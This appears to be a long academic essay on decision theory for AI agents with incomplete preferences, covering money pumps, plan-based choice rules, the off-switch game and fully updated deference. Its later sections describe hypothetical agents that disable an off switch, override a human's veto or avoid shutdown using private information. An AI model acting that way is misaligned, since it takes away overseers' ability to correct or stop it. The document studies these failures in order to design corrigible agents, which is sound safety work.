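| Plan | Mushroom | Anchovy | Pepperoni | John's expected score | David's expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse both offers | 60% | 40% | 0% | 1.8 | 1.6 |
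| Accept only anchovy | 0% | 100% | 0% | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| Accept only pepperoni | 60% | 0% | 40% | 1.4 | 2.4 |
| Accept both | 0% | 60% | 40% | 2.6 | 1.8 |
| The contract | 20% | 40% | 40% | 2.2 | 2.0 |

Compared with refusing both offers, the contract gives each member another 0.4. A committee that vetoes trades one at a time misses this gain.

The result depends on several assumptions:

- *Uncertainty about the offers.* Both trades must have some chance of arising, and the members must sign before they know which one they will face. If they already have mushroom and expect only the offer of anchovy, David has nothing to gain.
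- *Shared probabilities.* John and David must both expect to gain on the same forecast, or their agreement could be spurious in the sense described earlier.
- *Enforcement.* If the committee starts with anchovy, John loses a point by keeping his promise.
- *A way to choose a contract.* Suppose a contract moves a probability of *f* from mushroom to anchovy and *g* from anchovy to pepperoni. John gains 2*f* − *g* and David gains 2*g* − *f*, so both gain whenever *g* is more than half of *f* and less than twice *f*.

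John wants a larger *f* and David a larger *g*, and their utility functions don't determine how to divide the gain. Soares says agents also need some idea of what each considers fair. The problem is again the lack of an exchange rate between utility functions, although here even a poor choice of contract within the range leaves everyone better off.

### Judging whole plans

Thornley replies that the example counts only against a short-sighted veto rule. The pizza table supports him, because an agent that applies unanimity to whole plans finds accepting both offers better than refusing both, and so never refuses both. It can do this without ranking anchovy against mushroom.

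Thornley also proposes a rule that blocks the original money pump. Under this rule, an agent never chooses an option worse than one it has already turned down. An agent that gives up the pie with cream for the sorbet must then refuse the plain pie. The rule doesn't require the agent to act against its preferences, because the sorbet and the plain pie are unranked.

In a longer series of choices, the rule does not force a bad choice on an agent that looks ahead. Suppose the agent turned down X and must now choose between Y and Z. The rule excludes Y because Y is worse than X, so the agent must take Z. This would be a bad choice if Z were worse than Y. But Z would then also be worse than X by transitivity, and an agent that foresaw being left with two options worse than X would have taken X. The proof assumes that strict preferences are transitive, that the agent knows what offers are coming,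 and that it can predict its own later choices.

Sami Petersen proves more general results in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023). His rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, first removes every plan that is worse than another available plan, and any plan exactly as good as a removed one. The agent may then choose any remaining plan that was not worse than another remaining plan at an earlier stage.

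Petersen considers several kinds of agent, because decision theorists disagree about how an agent should treat its own future choices.

| How the agent chooses | Conditions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One step at a time, using only the first part of the rule | Certain outcomes | Its preferences never force it into a sure loss |
| Makes a new plan at every step | Certain outcomes, or uncertain events whose probabilities don't depend on what it plans to do afterwards | It never follows a plan that is worse than another available plan |
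| Works backwards from its last choice | Certain or uncertain outcomes | The same |
| Makes one plan and keeps to it | Certain or uncertain outcomes | The same, by construction |

Petersen assumes that no cycle of preferences contains a strict preference, which is weaker than assuming full transitivity. He also assumes precise probabilities and preferences that stay the same over time. The results in the table are for agents that know the structure of their decision problem. An agent with a fixed utility set and one probability distribution can meet these conditions.

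But these theorems don't guarantee the protection that the inertia rule gives. In the pizza example, Petersen's rule allows the agent to accept only anchovy, which lowers David's expected score from 1.6 to 1.0. No other plan in the table is unanimously better, so the agent wastes nothing in that sense, but it overrides David's veto. To keep the veto, a designer could allow only plans that are unanimously better than the default plan of refusing both. That leaves accepting both, the contract, and other mixtures that raise both scores.

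### Does planning complete the preferences?

An agent with unranked options might have to behave as if it had a complete ranking to avoid throwing away gains. Petersen calls this the trammelling concern. It matters most to designers who want the agent to keep the gaps in its ranking, including Thornley, whose proposal in *The shutdown problem* depends on them.

Petersen argues that making a plan doesn't fill gaps in an agent's preferences. For example, a hungry and thirsty mule might be unable to compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. Once it walks towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but it could equally well have set off towards the water, and it might do so if it faced the same choice again.

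In a discussion of Petersen's article, Wentworth objects that this moves the completion of the agent's preferences to the start. The agent picks a plan in some unspecified way and from then on acts as though it had complete preferences that fit the plan. A designer who cares about what the agent does would find little reassurance in the fact that another plan was once permissible.

The mathematics partly supports both positions. If an agent has finitely many plans and utility functions and can randomize freely among its plans, a plan is undominated exactly when it maximizes some weighted average of the functions, with positive weight on each. In the pizza example, accepting both offers maximizes the average for any weight on John between one-third and two-thirds. An observer who sees the agent carry out one undominated plan can therefore always describe the agent as maximizing a single utility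 function.

But a description of one plan doesn't determine what the agent would do in another problem, or in a second run of the same one. The next time, it could accept only anchovy, which requires a weight on John of at least two-thirds. The agent's preferences are complete in the ordinary sense only if the same weights explain all the choices it would make. Whether Wentworth's objection matters in practice depends on how much of the agent's behaviour one early plan controls.

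Unexpected offers can create a stronger form of completion. Suppose an agent chose the sorbet over the pie with cream, expecting no further offers, and is then offered the plain pie in exchange for the sorbet. Under an extension of Petersen's rule, it must refuse because it could have had the pie with cream. It now consistently keeps the sorbet even though the sorbet and the plain pie are unranked.

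Petersen proves limits on this effect for agents in worlds without chance events. If no new outcomes appear, none of the original gaps close. If new ones appear, choice among unranked outcomes stays arbitrary as long as no outcome anywhere is better than any of them. He also proves a lower bound on how many outcomes remain subject to this arbitrary choice, by dividing outcomes into classes so that two outcomes are comparable exactly when they are in the same class.

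Many utility sets don't divide up this way. In the earlier example, the pie with plenty of cream scored 8 and 6, so it is better than both the plain pie and the sorbet, which are unranked against each other. Comparability isn't transitive here, so that lower bound doesn't apply. The more general result still applies, but only to outcomes that no other outcome beats, and an agent may spend most of its time choosing among worse ones.

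### Does the contract need real subagents?

The pizza contract story involves two people who can bargain, but a machine with a utility set may contain nothing like them. Petersen distinguishes between a group built from several agents and a single agent with incomplete preferences. He regards collusion as a major difficulty for anyone designing such a group, but he doesn't mention subagents in his theorems.

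Wentworth thinks that if subagents would agree to a trade, a single agent with the same incomplete preferences would commit to the same behaviour. He adds that he has never worked through the mathematics. Petersen asks for an example in which the agent itself, rather than its subagents, strictly prefers the commitment.

The pizza contract is such an example if the agent starts with a short-sighted veto rule. John's and David's scores can serve as two utility functions in one agent. The contract scores 2.2 and 2.0, while refusing both offers scores 1.8 and 1.6, so the contract is better by the unanimity rule and no bargaining is needed. But the contract brings no such improvement for an agent that already follows Petersen's rule, because that agent would not have planned to refuse both offers.

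Real subagents might also conceal what they want, or refuse a fair contract to get a better one. A single agent with two scoring functions doesn't have these problems. It can pick any contract that both functions approve, though it still needs a way to choose among them and a reason to carry out its choice.

### The coin toss

As the earlier coin example showed, an agent may approve a toss between two options it would refuse separately, and then have reason to refuse whichever one comes up. Suppose the status quo scores 0 on both *u* and *v*, option *p* scores 3 on *u* and −1 on *v*, and option *q* scores −1 on *u* and 3 on *v*. A fair toss has an expected score of 1 on each function, but whichever option comes up, backing out would raise the score on one function from −1 to 0.

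Whether the agent backs out depends on the current status quo. If the agent still has to carry out *p*, doing nothing scores 0 on both functions and the veto blocks *p*. If a machine carries out *p* automatically, *p* is the status quo, and the same veto blocks reversing it because that would lower the score on *u* from 3 to 0. A designer can therefore make the agent keep its commitment by letting the result take effect without another decision. For the same reason, an agent that can start such a machine can get around later vetoes.

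Accepting the toss raises expected utility on both *u* and *v* as long as the chance of *p* is between 25 and 75 percent. If the agent learns beforehand that the coin will land on *p*, or that it will land on *q*, it refuses. Looking at the coin first therefore lowers its expected utility by one point on each function. A maximizer with one utility function never expects to lose from free information, but an agent that applies the inertia rule to each decision might do better by staying ignorant.

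*Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) presents this sort of pattern as a conflict between Negative Dominance and independence. Under Negative Dominance, one gamble is better than another only if some possible outcome of the first is better than some possible outcome of the second. Approving the coin toss violates this, because neither *p* nor *q* is better than the status quo. The paper proves that the two principles are incompatible when preferences are incomplete over a rich enough set of outcomes. Unanimity over expected utilities satisfies independence, so it must violate Negative Dominance.

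There is more reason to object to the toss if the whole utility set is the agent's goal, because the agent has then approved a gamble that is certain to produce something no better than what it had. If instead one function in the set is correct and the agent doesn't know which, the toss gains one point in expectation on the correct function, whichever it is.

Commitment looks better over many independent tosses of this kind. After ten tosses, the chance that at least one function's total is below zero is about 11 percent. After 100, it is less than one in a million. An agent that backs out each time stays at zero. Soares gives a similar case in which Alice and Bob will face one of two equally likely trades. Either Alice gains $1,000,000 and Bob loses $1, or the reverse. They can't pay each other afterwards, but he expects smart traders to agree in advance to accept whichever trade comes up.

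### Elga's two bets

The philosopher Adam Elga developed a related argument against imprecise probabilities. Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, considers someone who thinks the chance of rain is anywhere from 10 to 80 percent and cares only about money. She knows that she will get two offers, one after the other:

| Offer | If it rains | If it doesn't | Expected value at 10% | Expected value at 80% |
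|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet A | −$10 | +$15 | $12.50 | −$5 |
| Bet B | +$15 | −$10 | −$7.50 | $10 |
| Both bets | +$5 | +$5 | $5 | $5 |

The agent ranks neither bet against not betting, but taking both guarantees $5. Elga thinks refusing both is plainly irrational. A person with a precise probability of rain would never refuse both, because bet A has a positive expected value if that probability is below 60 percent, and bet B does if it is above 40 percent.

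The same problem arises for an agent with two utility functions and one probability distribution when one option scores 12.5 on the first function and −5 on the second, another scores −7.5 and 10, and their effects add up. Taking both options would then score 5 on each function.

Elga asks what rule could forbid refusing both bets without in effect requiring a precise probability. One proposal is that refusing bet A should narrow the person's probability range to between 60 and 80 percent, which would make bet B attractive. He objects that this changes her beliefs without evidence. If she could reasonably wear either a rain poncho or a suede jacket, putting on the poncho shouldn't make her more confident that it will rain.

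The objection applies equally to narrowing a set of utility functions when the functions are hypotheses about what a human wants, because the agent's own choice is not evidence about which hypotheses are right. The objection is weaker if the set is simply the goal, but narrowing would still be dangerous because the agent could discard the one function that would have blocked a later disaster.

Another proposal is that the agent should plan to accept bet B if she refuses bet A, and then keep to the plan. Elga imagines Sally deciding whether to accept bet B in two cases. In one she has already refused bet A, and in the other she was never offered it. Bet B has the same consequences in both cases, so he sees no reason why she must accept it in the first but may refuse it in the second. A bare rule against breaking plans seems to him no better than a bare rule against breaking mirrors. He makes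 the same objection to a proposal that judges whole sequences of actions.

Several philosophers have disputed his conclusion. Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, argue that people with imprecise probabilities can make reasonable sequences of decisions. Sud (2013), in *A forward looking decision rule for imprecise credences*, offers a rule that handles the two bets, then presents a more complicated puzzle that is harder to avoid.

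Mahtani (2016), in *Imprecise Probabilities and Unstable Betting Behaviour*, explains that foresight is enough to secure the gain under some rules. Suppose the woman follows the worst-case rule. If she has accepted bet A, adding bet B raises her lowest expected value from −$5 to $5, so she will accept it. If she has refused bet A, bet B would lower it from $0 to −$7.50, so she will refuse. Because she can predict both responses, the first offer becomes a choice between a certain $5 and nothing, and she accepts. Under a rule that merely permits either choice, she can't predict how she will respond to bet B, so foresight doesn't help.

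Bewley's inertia rule makes her choices predictable, but predicting them doesn't help her. Once she has bet A, adding bet B could change her expected winnings by anything from −$7.50 to $10, so she keeps bet A alone. If she has refused bet A, she refuses bet B for the same reason. She can therefore foresee that she will refuse bet B either way. This makes the first offer a choice between bet A and nothing, and she refuses bet A too. An agent that follows the inertia rule at each step therefore misses the $5 even with perfect foresight.

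The agent can get the money by applying the rule to the whole plan. Accepting both bets is better than the status quo under every probability, and the agent only has to stick to the plan after the first bet. Thornley's rule also avoids refusing both, but it would let the agent refuse bet A and then require it to accept bet B, which has a negative expected value under some probabilities. Committing to both bets is the better solution for an agent meant never to fall below the status quo on any function.

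Elga's objection to plans is about what rationality requires, and a designer can build an agent that keeps its plans without settling that question. Making the agent's commitment to its plans last is harder, because an agent that can rewrite its own rules might remove it.

Ranking every pair of options would not be enough to avoid all money pumps either. Elga and Gustafsson (2026), in *Money pumps for agents who are ambiguity-averse or ambiguity-seeking*, study agents with complete preferences who favour known odds, as an agent following the worst-case rule does with Ellsberg's urns. Such an agent might prefer betting that a coin will land heads to betting that aliens exist, and also prefer betting that the coin will land tails to betting that aliens don't exist.

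Suppose the agent will learn whether "the coin landed heads" and "aliens exist" have the same truth value. If they do, a bet on heads pays exactly when a bet on aliens does, so the agent no longer has a reason to prefer the coin. If they don't, a bet on heads pays exactly when a bet *against* aliens does, so if the agent still prefers betting on heads to betting on aliens, it must prefer betting against aliens to betting against heads. Whatever it learns, at least one of its original preferences for the coin disappears or reverses. Elga and Gustafsson show that this makes it vulnerable to a money pump. A designer who completes an agent's preferences with the worst-case rule could therefore remove one source of waste but introduce another.

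### A theorem or a tendency?

AI safety researchers have often claimed that "coherence theorems" show that capable agents must maximize expected utility or else follow dominated plans. Thornley examines the theorems usually cited and finds that none proves this. The theorems of Savage and of von Neumann and Morgenstern show how to represent preferences that already satisfy the axioms. Dutch book arguments, which show that people with inconsistent probabilities can accept bets that guarantee a loss, constrain beliefs, not preferences. The complete class theorem connects undominated policies to expected utility, but it assumes complete preferences.

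The result about weighted averages comes closest to what those researchers wanted. It shows that an agent that has a finite utility set and avoids dominated plans can look as if it maximizes a single utility function within one decision problem. It doesn't show that the agent must use the same weights in other problems, and it gives no reason to think that a trained system will avoid dominated plans. So no theorem shows that capable agents must have complete preferences.

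Training could still produce pressure towards them. Reinforcement learning usually rewards a system with a single number. If the system often loses reward by refusing pairs of trades like those in the pizza example, training will favour versions of it that refuse less. Wentworth and Soares disagree about how far to generalize from such pressure. In their dialogue, Wentworth argues that competition removes systems that others can drain of resources, but puts much less pressure on systems that only pass up gains. He notes that the pancreas and the thalamus don't make side deals over the body's energy supply. Soares replies that pancreases aren't a threat to humanity, and that he expects any AI powerful enough to matter will take free gains.

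If Soares is right, a powerful system probably won't keep the short-sighted veto. But it could earn the reward that this veto misses in either of two ways. It could plan ahead and keep its commitments while leaving many of its options unranked, or it could settle on fixed weights and become an ordinary maximizer. Some kinds of training may therefore push systems towards completeness, and how strongly they do so depends on how often the training tasks penalize gaps in the ranking that planning can't work around.

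## When the agent lets a human decide

An agent that can't rank its options could let a person choose, which AI safety researchers call *deference*. Some of them have hoped that an agent unsure of what people want would defer without being forced to. The best-known argument for this uses a simple game about an off switch.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot whose goal is to maximize a human's utility. The robot is considering an action worth *U* to her, but it doesn't know the value of *U*. It can act at once, which yields *U*, switch itself off, which yields 0, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the human either allows the action, which yields *U*, or switches the robot off, which yields 0.

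A rational human allows the action whenever *U* is zero or more. Waiting therefore yields *U* when the action is good for her and 0 when it is bad, and neither of the robot's other choices can beat that. The expected gain from waiting, compared with the better of the other two choices, is

Δ = min{ E[*U* | *U* > 0] × P(*U* > 0), E[−*U* | *U* < 0] × P(*U* < 0) }.

The first term is how much better waiting is than switching off, and the second is how much better it is than acting at once. If the action is equally likely to be worth 4 or −2, acting at once has an expected value of 1 and waiting has an expected value of 2, so Δ is 1. Δ is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad, even if it is almost sure that the action is good.

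The argument works because the human's decision carries information about *U*. Lightning could also switch the robot off, but it would do so whether the robot's action was good or bad, so the robot has no similar reason to leave itself exposed to lightning.

The argument for letting a human decide is weaker if she can make mistakes. A robot that already knows *U* learns nothing from her decision and does worse whenever she makes a mistake, so it is willing to wait for her only if she never makes one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say, for example, that a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not offer the toddler an off switch.

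They also model a human who is more likely to err when little is at stake. She allows the action with probability 1/(1 + e^(−*U*/β)), where a larger β means more errors. If the robot's belief about *U* is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², then

Δ = σ² × E[slope] − |μ| × P(correction).

The slope is how quickly her probability of allowing the action rises with *U*, and a correction is a decision that overrules the robot's best guess. The robot should wait when it is very uncertain and her decisions track *U* closely, but not when it is confident and she often overrules it by mistake. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the calculation to arbitrary beliefs and patterns of human error, and shows that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

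Hadfield-Menell and colleagues calculate that a robot becomes less useful if its designer tries to guarantee deference by making it more uncertain than the evidence warrants. In their calculations, the loss is larger when the robot has more actions to choose from.

### The game with a utility set

Now suppose the robot has a utility set instead of a probability distribution over *U*. The action scores 4 if the human's utility function is the first in the set and −2 if it is the second. The human knows which function is hers, but the robot doesn't.

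| Choice | If the first function is hers | If the second function is hers |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 4 | −2 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Ask, at no cost | 4 | 0 |
| Ask, at a cost of 0.1 | 3.9 | −0.1 |

She approves the action in the first case and rejects it in the second, so if asking is free, it scores 4 and 0. On both functions, asking is at least as good as acting at once or doing nothing. It is better than acting at once on the second function and better than doing nothing on the first. The unanimity rule therefore favours asking over both alternatives, and the robot needs no probabilities to reach this result.

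Each column of the table combines a utility function with a forecast of what a human with that function would do. The earlier safeguard against spurious unanimity, which pairs every function with every forecast, would break the calculation because it would add a human who has the first function but rejects the action anyway. In that case, asking scores 0 and acting scores 4. Leaving that combination out is reasonable only if the human knows her own function and follows it.

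### When asking has a cost

Suppose asking lowers utility by 0.1, perhaps because it takes up her time. Asking is now slightly worse than acting at once if the first function is hers, since she would have said yes, and slightly worse than doing nothing if the second is hers, since she would have said no. Without free asking, no option in the table's other rows is unanimously better than another, so the robot keeps its default. If the default is to do nothing, the robot never asks, even if asking lowers utility by only one millionth.

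When asking carries a small penalty, a Bayesian robot behaves more sensibly. If it gives the first function a probability of *q*, asking has an expected value of 4*q* − 0.1, acting has 6*q* − 2, and doing nothing has 0. Asking is best when *q* is between 0.025 and 0.95. As the penalty shrinks to zero, this range widens to all values between 0 and 1.

In a related result, Benavoli and colleagues prove that a robot with a single utility function never defers to a human, even a perfectly rational one, if it is penalized for sending messages and is certain of the human's utility. They conclude that a human who values her supervisory role should not impose this penalty.

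A robot with a utility set can still have a reason to ask a question, even if asking lowers its score, when every possible answer would lead to a useful action. Suppose a second action scores −2 on the first function and 4 on the second. If the robot asks which action she wants, it scores 3.9 whichever function is hers, so asking is unanimously better than doing nothing. Neither action alone is unanimously better than doing nothing. A question about which of several plans to follow can therefore pass the unanimity test when a yes-or-no question about one plan fails.

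A designer could also make asking the default. With only the original action available, the robot would then keep asking as long as doing so lowered utility by less than 2, because neither acting nor doing nothing would be unanimously better than asking. A Bayesian robot that gave the two functions equal probability would stop asking once it lowered utility by more than 1. Making asking the default protects the human's say over the decision, but the robot could ask her many questions that aren't worth her time.

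### When the whole set is the goal

The calculation so far assumes that one of the functions is correct and that the human knows which. If the whole set is the goal, no single function is correct, so she has no such knowledge. Suppose she would approve the action with probability *r*, perhaps because she tosses a coin or follows her mood. Asking her then has an expected score of 4*r* on the first function and −2*r* on the second.

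For any *r* strictly between 0 and 1, asking the human is unranked against both acting at once and doing nothing. A robot that may choose any undominated option can ask but doesn't have to. A robot that follows the inertia rule asks only if asking is its default. The designer may still have good reasons to want a human to decide, such as accountability, but the robot's utility set doesn't include them unless the designer adds them.

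The human may also know facts that the robot doesn't. Suppose a plan scores 4 on one utility function and 1 on the other if a bridge is sound, and −2 on both if it isn't, and the robot thinks each is equally likely. Going ahead scores 1 and −0.5 in expectation, and doing nothing scores 0 on both. If the human knows the state of the bridge, the robot can ask her and go ahead only if it is sound. This scores 2 and 0.5 in expectation, or 1.9 and 0.4 if asking lowers each score by 0.1. Asking is then unanimously better than both going ahead and doing nothing. A robot whose goal is the whole set therefore has reason to ask about facts like the state of the bridge, but not necessarily about how to resolve a hard choice.

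### Learning from a human's comparisons

In the original game, the robot starts with a belief about *U*. Benavoli and colleagues add a stage in which it forms that belief from evidence. They model the interaction as a *signalling game*, in which one player has private information and sends a message to the other. The human's message is a list of her comparisons between options. The robot uses it to estimate her utility function, finds a new option that might improve on her status quo, and then has the same three choices as in the original game. The single-function results first appeared in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025).

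In one of their examples, a customer-service assistant deals with a customer who wants a refund for a defective product. The human's status quo might be to refund immediately. The assistant may think the human would prefer to have the product sent back and checked first, and it has to decide whether to do this without consulting her.

In this model, an error-prone human compares options after adding random noise to each one's utility, so she is most likely to choose wrongly when two options have similar utilities. The table gives the results for one utility function (Proposition 1 in the paper) and for several (Proposition 5).

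| Human | Robot | One utility function | Several utility functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | Certain | Deferring is as good as the best alternative | Deferring is never dominated |
| Error-prone | Certain | Deferring is never best | Deferring is always dominated |
| Rational | Uncertain | Deferring is always best | Deferring is never dominated |
| Error-prone | Uncertain | It depends on the numbers | It depends on the numbers |

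For one function, the third row holds because deferring to a rational human yields the better of the two options, whichever it turns out to be. The expected value of the better option can't be lower than that of either option alone.

Benavoli and colleagues tested these results in 1,000 simulations. In each, they drew a random utility function, generated 30 noisy comparisons from it, and had the robot estimate the function in four ways. The robot never deferred when it used a single best estimate, as a standard neural network would. It did defer when it used any of three methods that represent uncertainty, and its decisions differed little between them. The first finding follows from the table's second row, so it is more a check on the calculation than new evidence. The similarity of the decisions under the other three methods is more informative, since it suggests that rough approximations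 to Bayesian updating can be good enough. But both the functions and the errors were simulated, so we can't infer from the results how often a robot would defer to real people.

They also examine which options the robot should propose. It could propose the option that most improves on the status quo, or the one the human is most likely to approve. They call the second strategy "corporate" because it would produce many rounds of messages, which suits a company that charges by use. If the human is rational and the robot knows her utility, this strategy allows the robot to propose any improvement, however small.

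### Where the result for several functions fails

With several utility functions, Benavoli and colleagues assume that the human keeps the status quo unless the new option dominates it. They note that their results hold in "the dominance case", where one option is strictly better than the other. Outside that case, a robot can do better on every function by bypassing a perfectly rational human.

Suppose the status quo scores 0 on both of a human's utility functions. The robot thinks a new option is equally likely to score 3 on the first and −1 on the second, or the reverse. The human knows which it is, but in either case the option is better on one function and worse on the other. It is therefore unranked against the status quo, and she rejects it, so deferring to her scores 0 on both functions. Acting without asking has an expected score of 1 on each, so the robot prefers it to deferring.

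This case works like the earlier coin toss, except that the human's knowledge replaces the coin. The robot gains by acting before anyone can find out which function will lose. The human might also have approved the gamble if she had to decide in advance, without knowing the scores. But she does know them, and the robot is overriding a veto that it can predict with certainty. Designers therefore can't rely on the unanimity rule to give the human the final say on unranked options.

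The table's second row has a similar limit. If the robot knows that an option scores 4 and −2 on two utility functions, the status quo scores 0 on both, and the human would approve the option half the time, then deferring scores 2 and −1. Neither the option nor the status quo dominates deferring, so the robot may still defer to an error-prone human.

### Forced choices make people look error-prone

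The earlier example of options 6.8 and 5.2 showed that a rational person with two utility functions may reverse herself when an interviewer makes her choose between options she can't rank. Benavoli and colleagues prove that if her weights on the two functions vary a little from one occasion to the next, her choices look much like those of someone with one utility function who makes random mistakes. The apparent noise is proportional to

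|(gain on the first function) − (gain on the second function)|,

where each gain is how much better one option scores than the other.

In that example, option 6.8 beats option 2.8 by 2.22 on the first function and by 1.26 on the second, so the two margins differ by 0.96. It beats option 5.2 by 0.37 on the first but loses by 5.83 on the second, so those margins differ by 6.20. The apparent noise is therefore more than six times as large for the pair she cannot rank. If her weight on the first function averages 90 percent with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, she usually picks 5.2 over 6.8 but picks 6.8 about 9 percent of the time.

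According to the second row of the table, a robot that is certain of its estimate and thinks she makes errors will not defer to her. Training a robot on forced choices could therefore make it trust her judgement too little. Letting people call two options incomparable removes this source of apparent error, but not real mistakes. A robot that represents its own uncertainty might have deferred either way.

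### Misleading answers

In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) argues that the off-switch theorem needs assumptions that real agents and people are unlikely to meet. In one of his examples, an AI assistant named Rob is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anywhere from −10 to 90, so booking without asking has an expected value of 40. If Rob asks, there is a 90 percent chance that Alice approves, and the booking is then worth 45 on average, so asking has an expected value of 40.5.

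Suppose Alice's answer is misleading with probability ε. She might lie or deceive herself, or Rob might mishear her. The expected value of deferring falls to 40.5 − 41ε, so Rob should book without asking if ε is above about 1.2 percent. Neth can construct a similar case for any error rate above zero by making Rob more confident that the booking is right.

Rob may be acting reasonably if his confidence is justified. But the off-switch game was meant to help designers who can't specify human preferences correctly, and Neth points out that they may find it just as hard to specify the right initial beliefs about those preferences. Russell's example of a climate plan that permanently turns the sky orange shows how serious a mistake in those beliefs could be, since a sufficiently confident assistant would carry out the plan without asking.

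An agent with a utility set fails in a different way. In the earlier table, if the human's answer is wrong 1 percent of the time, asking scores 3.96 on the first function and −0.02 on the second. This leaves it unranked against doing nothing, as it was when asking carried a small penalty. Acting at once still scores −2 on the second function. If the default is to do nothing, the inertia rule therefore blocks both options, and the agent neither asks nor acts. In the orange-sky case, a single function that gives enough weight to the colour of the sky would stop the plan, however confident the agent was about everything else. This is an advantage over Rob, but only if someone has put that function in the set.

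### Refusing free information

Deferring also differs from learning, because when Rob defers, he has to do as Alice says. If he could hear her answer and then decide for himself, listening could never lower his expected utility. But with an error rate of 2 percent, he would book the hotel whatever she said. Neth calls an agent that listens and then ignores us "cold comfort".

The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free information is never harmful to agents that maximize expected utility and are certain that they will update by Bayes' rule. Neth doubts that AI agents will have this certainty, because exact updating is computationally intractable and an advanced agent would know that its own updating might go wrong. He adds that agents with imprecise probabilities may not value free information either.

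The coin and the aliens from the earlier money pump illustrate this. Suppose a bet wins 3 if a fair coin lands heads and loses 1 if it lands tails. Its expected value is 1, so an agent following Bewley's rule accepts it. The agent thinks the probability that aliens exist is between 10 and 90 percent. Before deciding, it can learn for free whether "the coin landed heads" and "aliens exist" have the same truth value.

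If the two statements match, the probability of heads is now the same as the probability of aliens, so the bet's expected value could be anything from −0.6 to 2.6. If they don't match, the range is the same. The agent refuses the bet in both cases, so by looking it loses an expected gain of 1 under every probability in its set. If the information came from a human, the agent would have a reason not to ask her.

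An agent that chooses whole plans and keeps to them avoids this loss, because it can plan to take the bet whatever it learns. But if the information is a human's answer, following that plan means asking her and then ignoring what she says.

Neth argues that assumptions strong enough to prove an agent will defer may not describe the agents that people build, and that little can be proved from weaker assumptions, which describe more agents. Benavoli and colleagues answer several objections of this kind. They say that their model already includes human error, that approximate updating is better than ignoring uncertainty, and that an agent with precise beliefs can still learn a human's incomplete preferences. These replies make deference more plausible in many cases but don't restore the guarantee, because in the last row of their table, whether the agent defers depends on the numbers.

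An agent may also bypass a rational human because it knows something she doesn't. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) shows that an AI with private information sometimes avoids shutdown even when the human is perfectly rational. Suppose the agent knows from an inspection that a bridge is sound, while the human thinks it is probably unsafe and would refuse to let the agent cross. If crossing scores 4 and 2 on the agent's two utility functions, and deferring scores 0 on both because she would refuse, unanimity favours crossing against her wishes. Telling her about the inspection would help only if she could receive the evidence and believe it. Benavoli and colleagues accept that differences in belief undermine their guarantees and leave the problem to future work.

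### Fully updated deference

An agent that defers only because it is uncertain has no reason to defer once it has learned enough. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* presents this as an obstacle to using uncertainty to make an AI accept correction. Even if we know more about an AI's goal than it does, the AI may do better by its own standards to study us, learn what we know, and then carry on without us than to let us shut it down.

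Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge a version of the problem. In their game, the robot learns about the human's utility only from her decision. If it had other sources of information, it might disable the switch, learn what it needed, and then decide for itself. *The Veto Variable* (2026) therefore describes deference as "hostage to the information architecture".

The unanimity rule can favour this strategy. In the earlier table, asking lowers both scores by 0.1, to 3.9 and −0.1, so the agent would not ask. Suppose it can instead disable the off switch, work out from her emails which function is hers, and act accordingly, all without lowering either score. This scores 4 and 0, which is unanimously better than both asking and doing nothing, so the agent would have a unanimous reason to disable the switch.

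If the agent has found the right function, its behaviour does no harm by her standards, except that she might mind losing the switch. The danger arises when the set doesn't include her function. Suppose her true function matches the first one on every choice in the emails but scores the new action −10. The agent concludes that the first function is hers and takes the action, which she would have stopped if she still had the switch.

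*CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes a dispute about this between the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Stuart Russell's Center for Human-Compatible AI. It gives the example of an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humans' favourite colour and is uncertain only about the colour. Asking people about colours would reduce the AI's uncertainty but bring it no closer to what they want.

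Defenders of assistance games reply that an agent with suitable initial beliefs stops deferring only when it knows what people want, and by then it would gain little by deferring. Critics want an AI to accept correction because its initial beliefs might be unsuitable. *The Veto Variable* cites work by Ryan Carey showing that an agent with wrong beliefs about a human's values or rationality can resist correction even within the framework meant to prevent such resistance. The two sides largely agree about the mathematics but disagree about whether anyone can define a learning process that reaches the right answer given enough evidence.

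### How evidence shrinks the set

A utility set has no probabilities, so a designer has to decide when evidence removes a function from it. If people sometimes make mistakes, no answer strictly rules out any function. One possible rule is to drop a function once the human's answers are at least 100 times more likely under another function in the set.

Suppose the set has two functions that predict opposite answers to every question, and the human follows her own function nine times in ten. Each answer makes the function that predicted it nine times more likely relative to the other. When one function leads by three answers, the ratio is 729 to 1, and the agent drops the other function. If one of the two is hers, the chance that the agent drops it by mistake is 1 in 730.

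But if neither function is hers, her answers might agree with each of them half the time. The lead then drifts at random until one function is ahead by three, which takes nine questions on average. The agent drops one wrong function and keeps the other, and with only one left, no disagreement can restrain it. A stricter threshold would delay this but not prevent it.

A designer could keep every function permanently. No amount of evidence would then remove the veto, but every mistaken objection would also remain, and the agent would gain little from learning about people's preferences.

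### A permanent veto for the human

A designer could also protect only one function from removal. In an online discussion of John Wentworth's 2019 argument that committees can have coherent incomplete preferences, a reader asked whether such committees might solve the problem of fully updated deference. The reader suggested that, in some sense, a designer just needs one member to veto every plan that would prevent people from reaching the off switch. Someone replied that this member would be a utility maximizer too, so someone would still have to write a utility function that favours leaving the switch alone. Another participant suggested looking at how an AI would handle uncertainty about what its objective refers to.

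This proposal does avoid the problem of the shrinking set. The protected function isn't a hypothesis about what the human wants, so evidence about her preferences doesn't count against it. In the emails example, a function that scores how likely she is to be able to stop the agent would block the plan to disable the switch, even if the plan scored well on the other functions.

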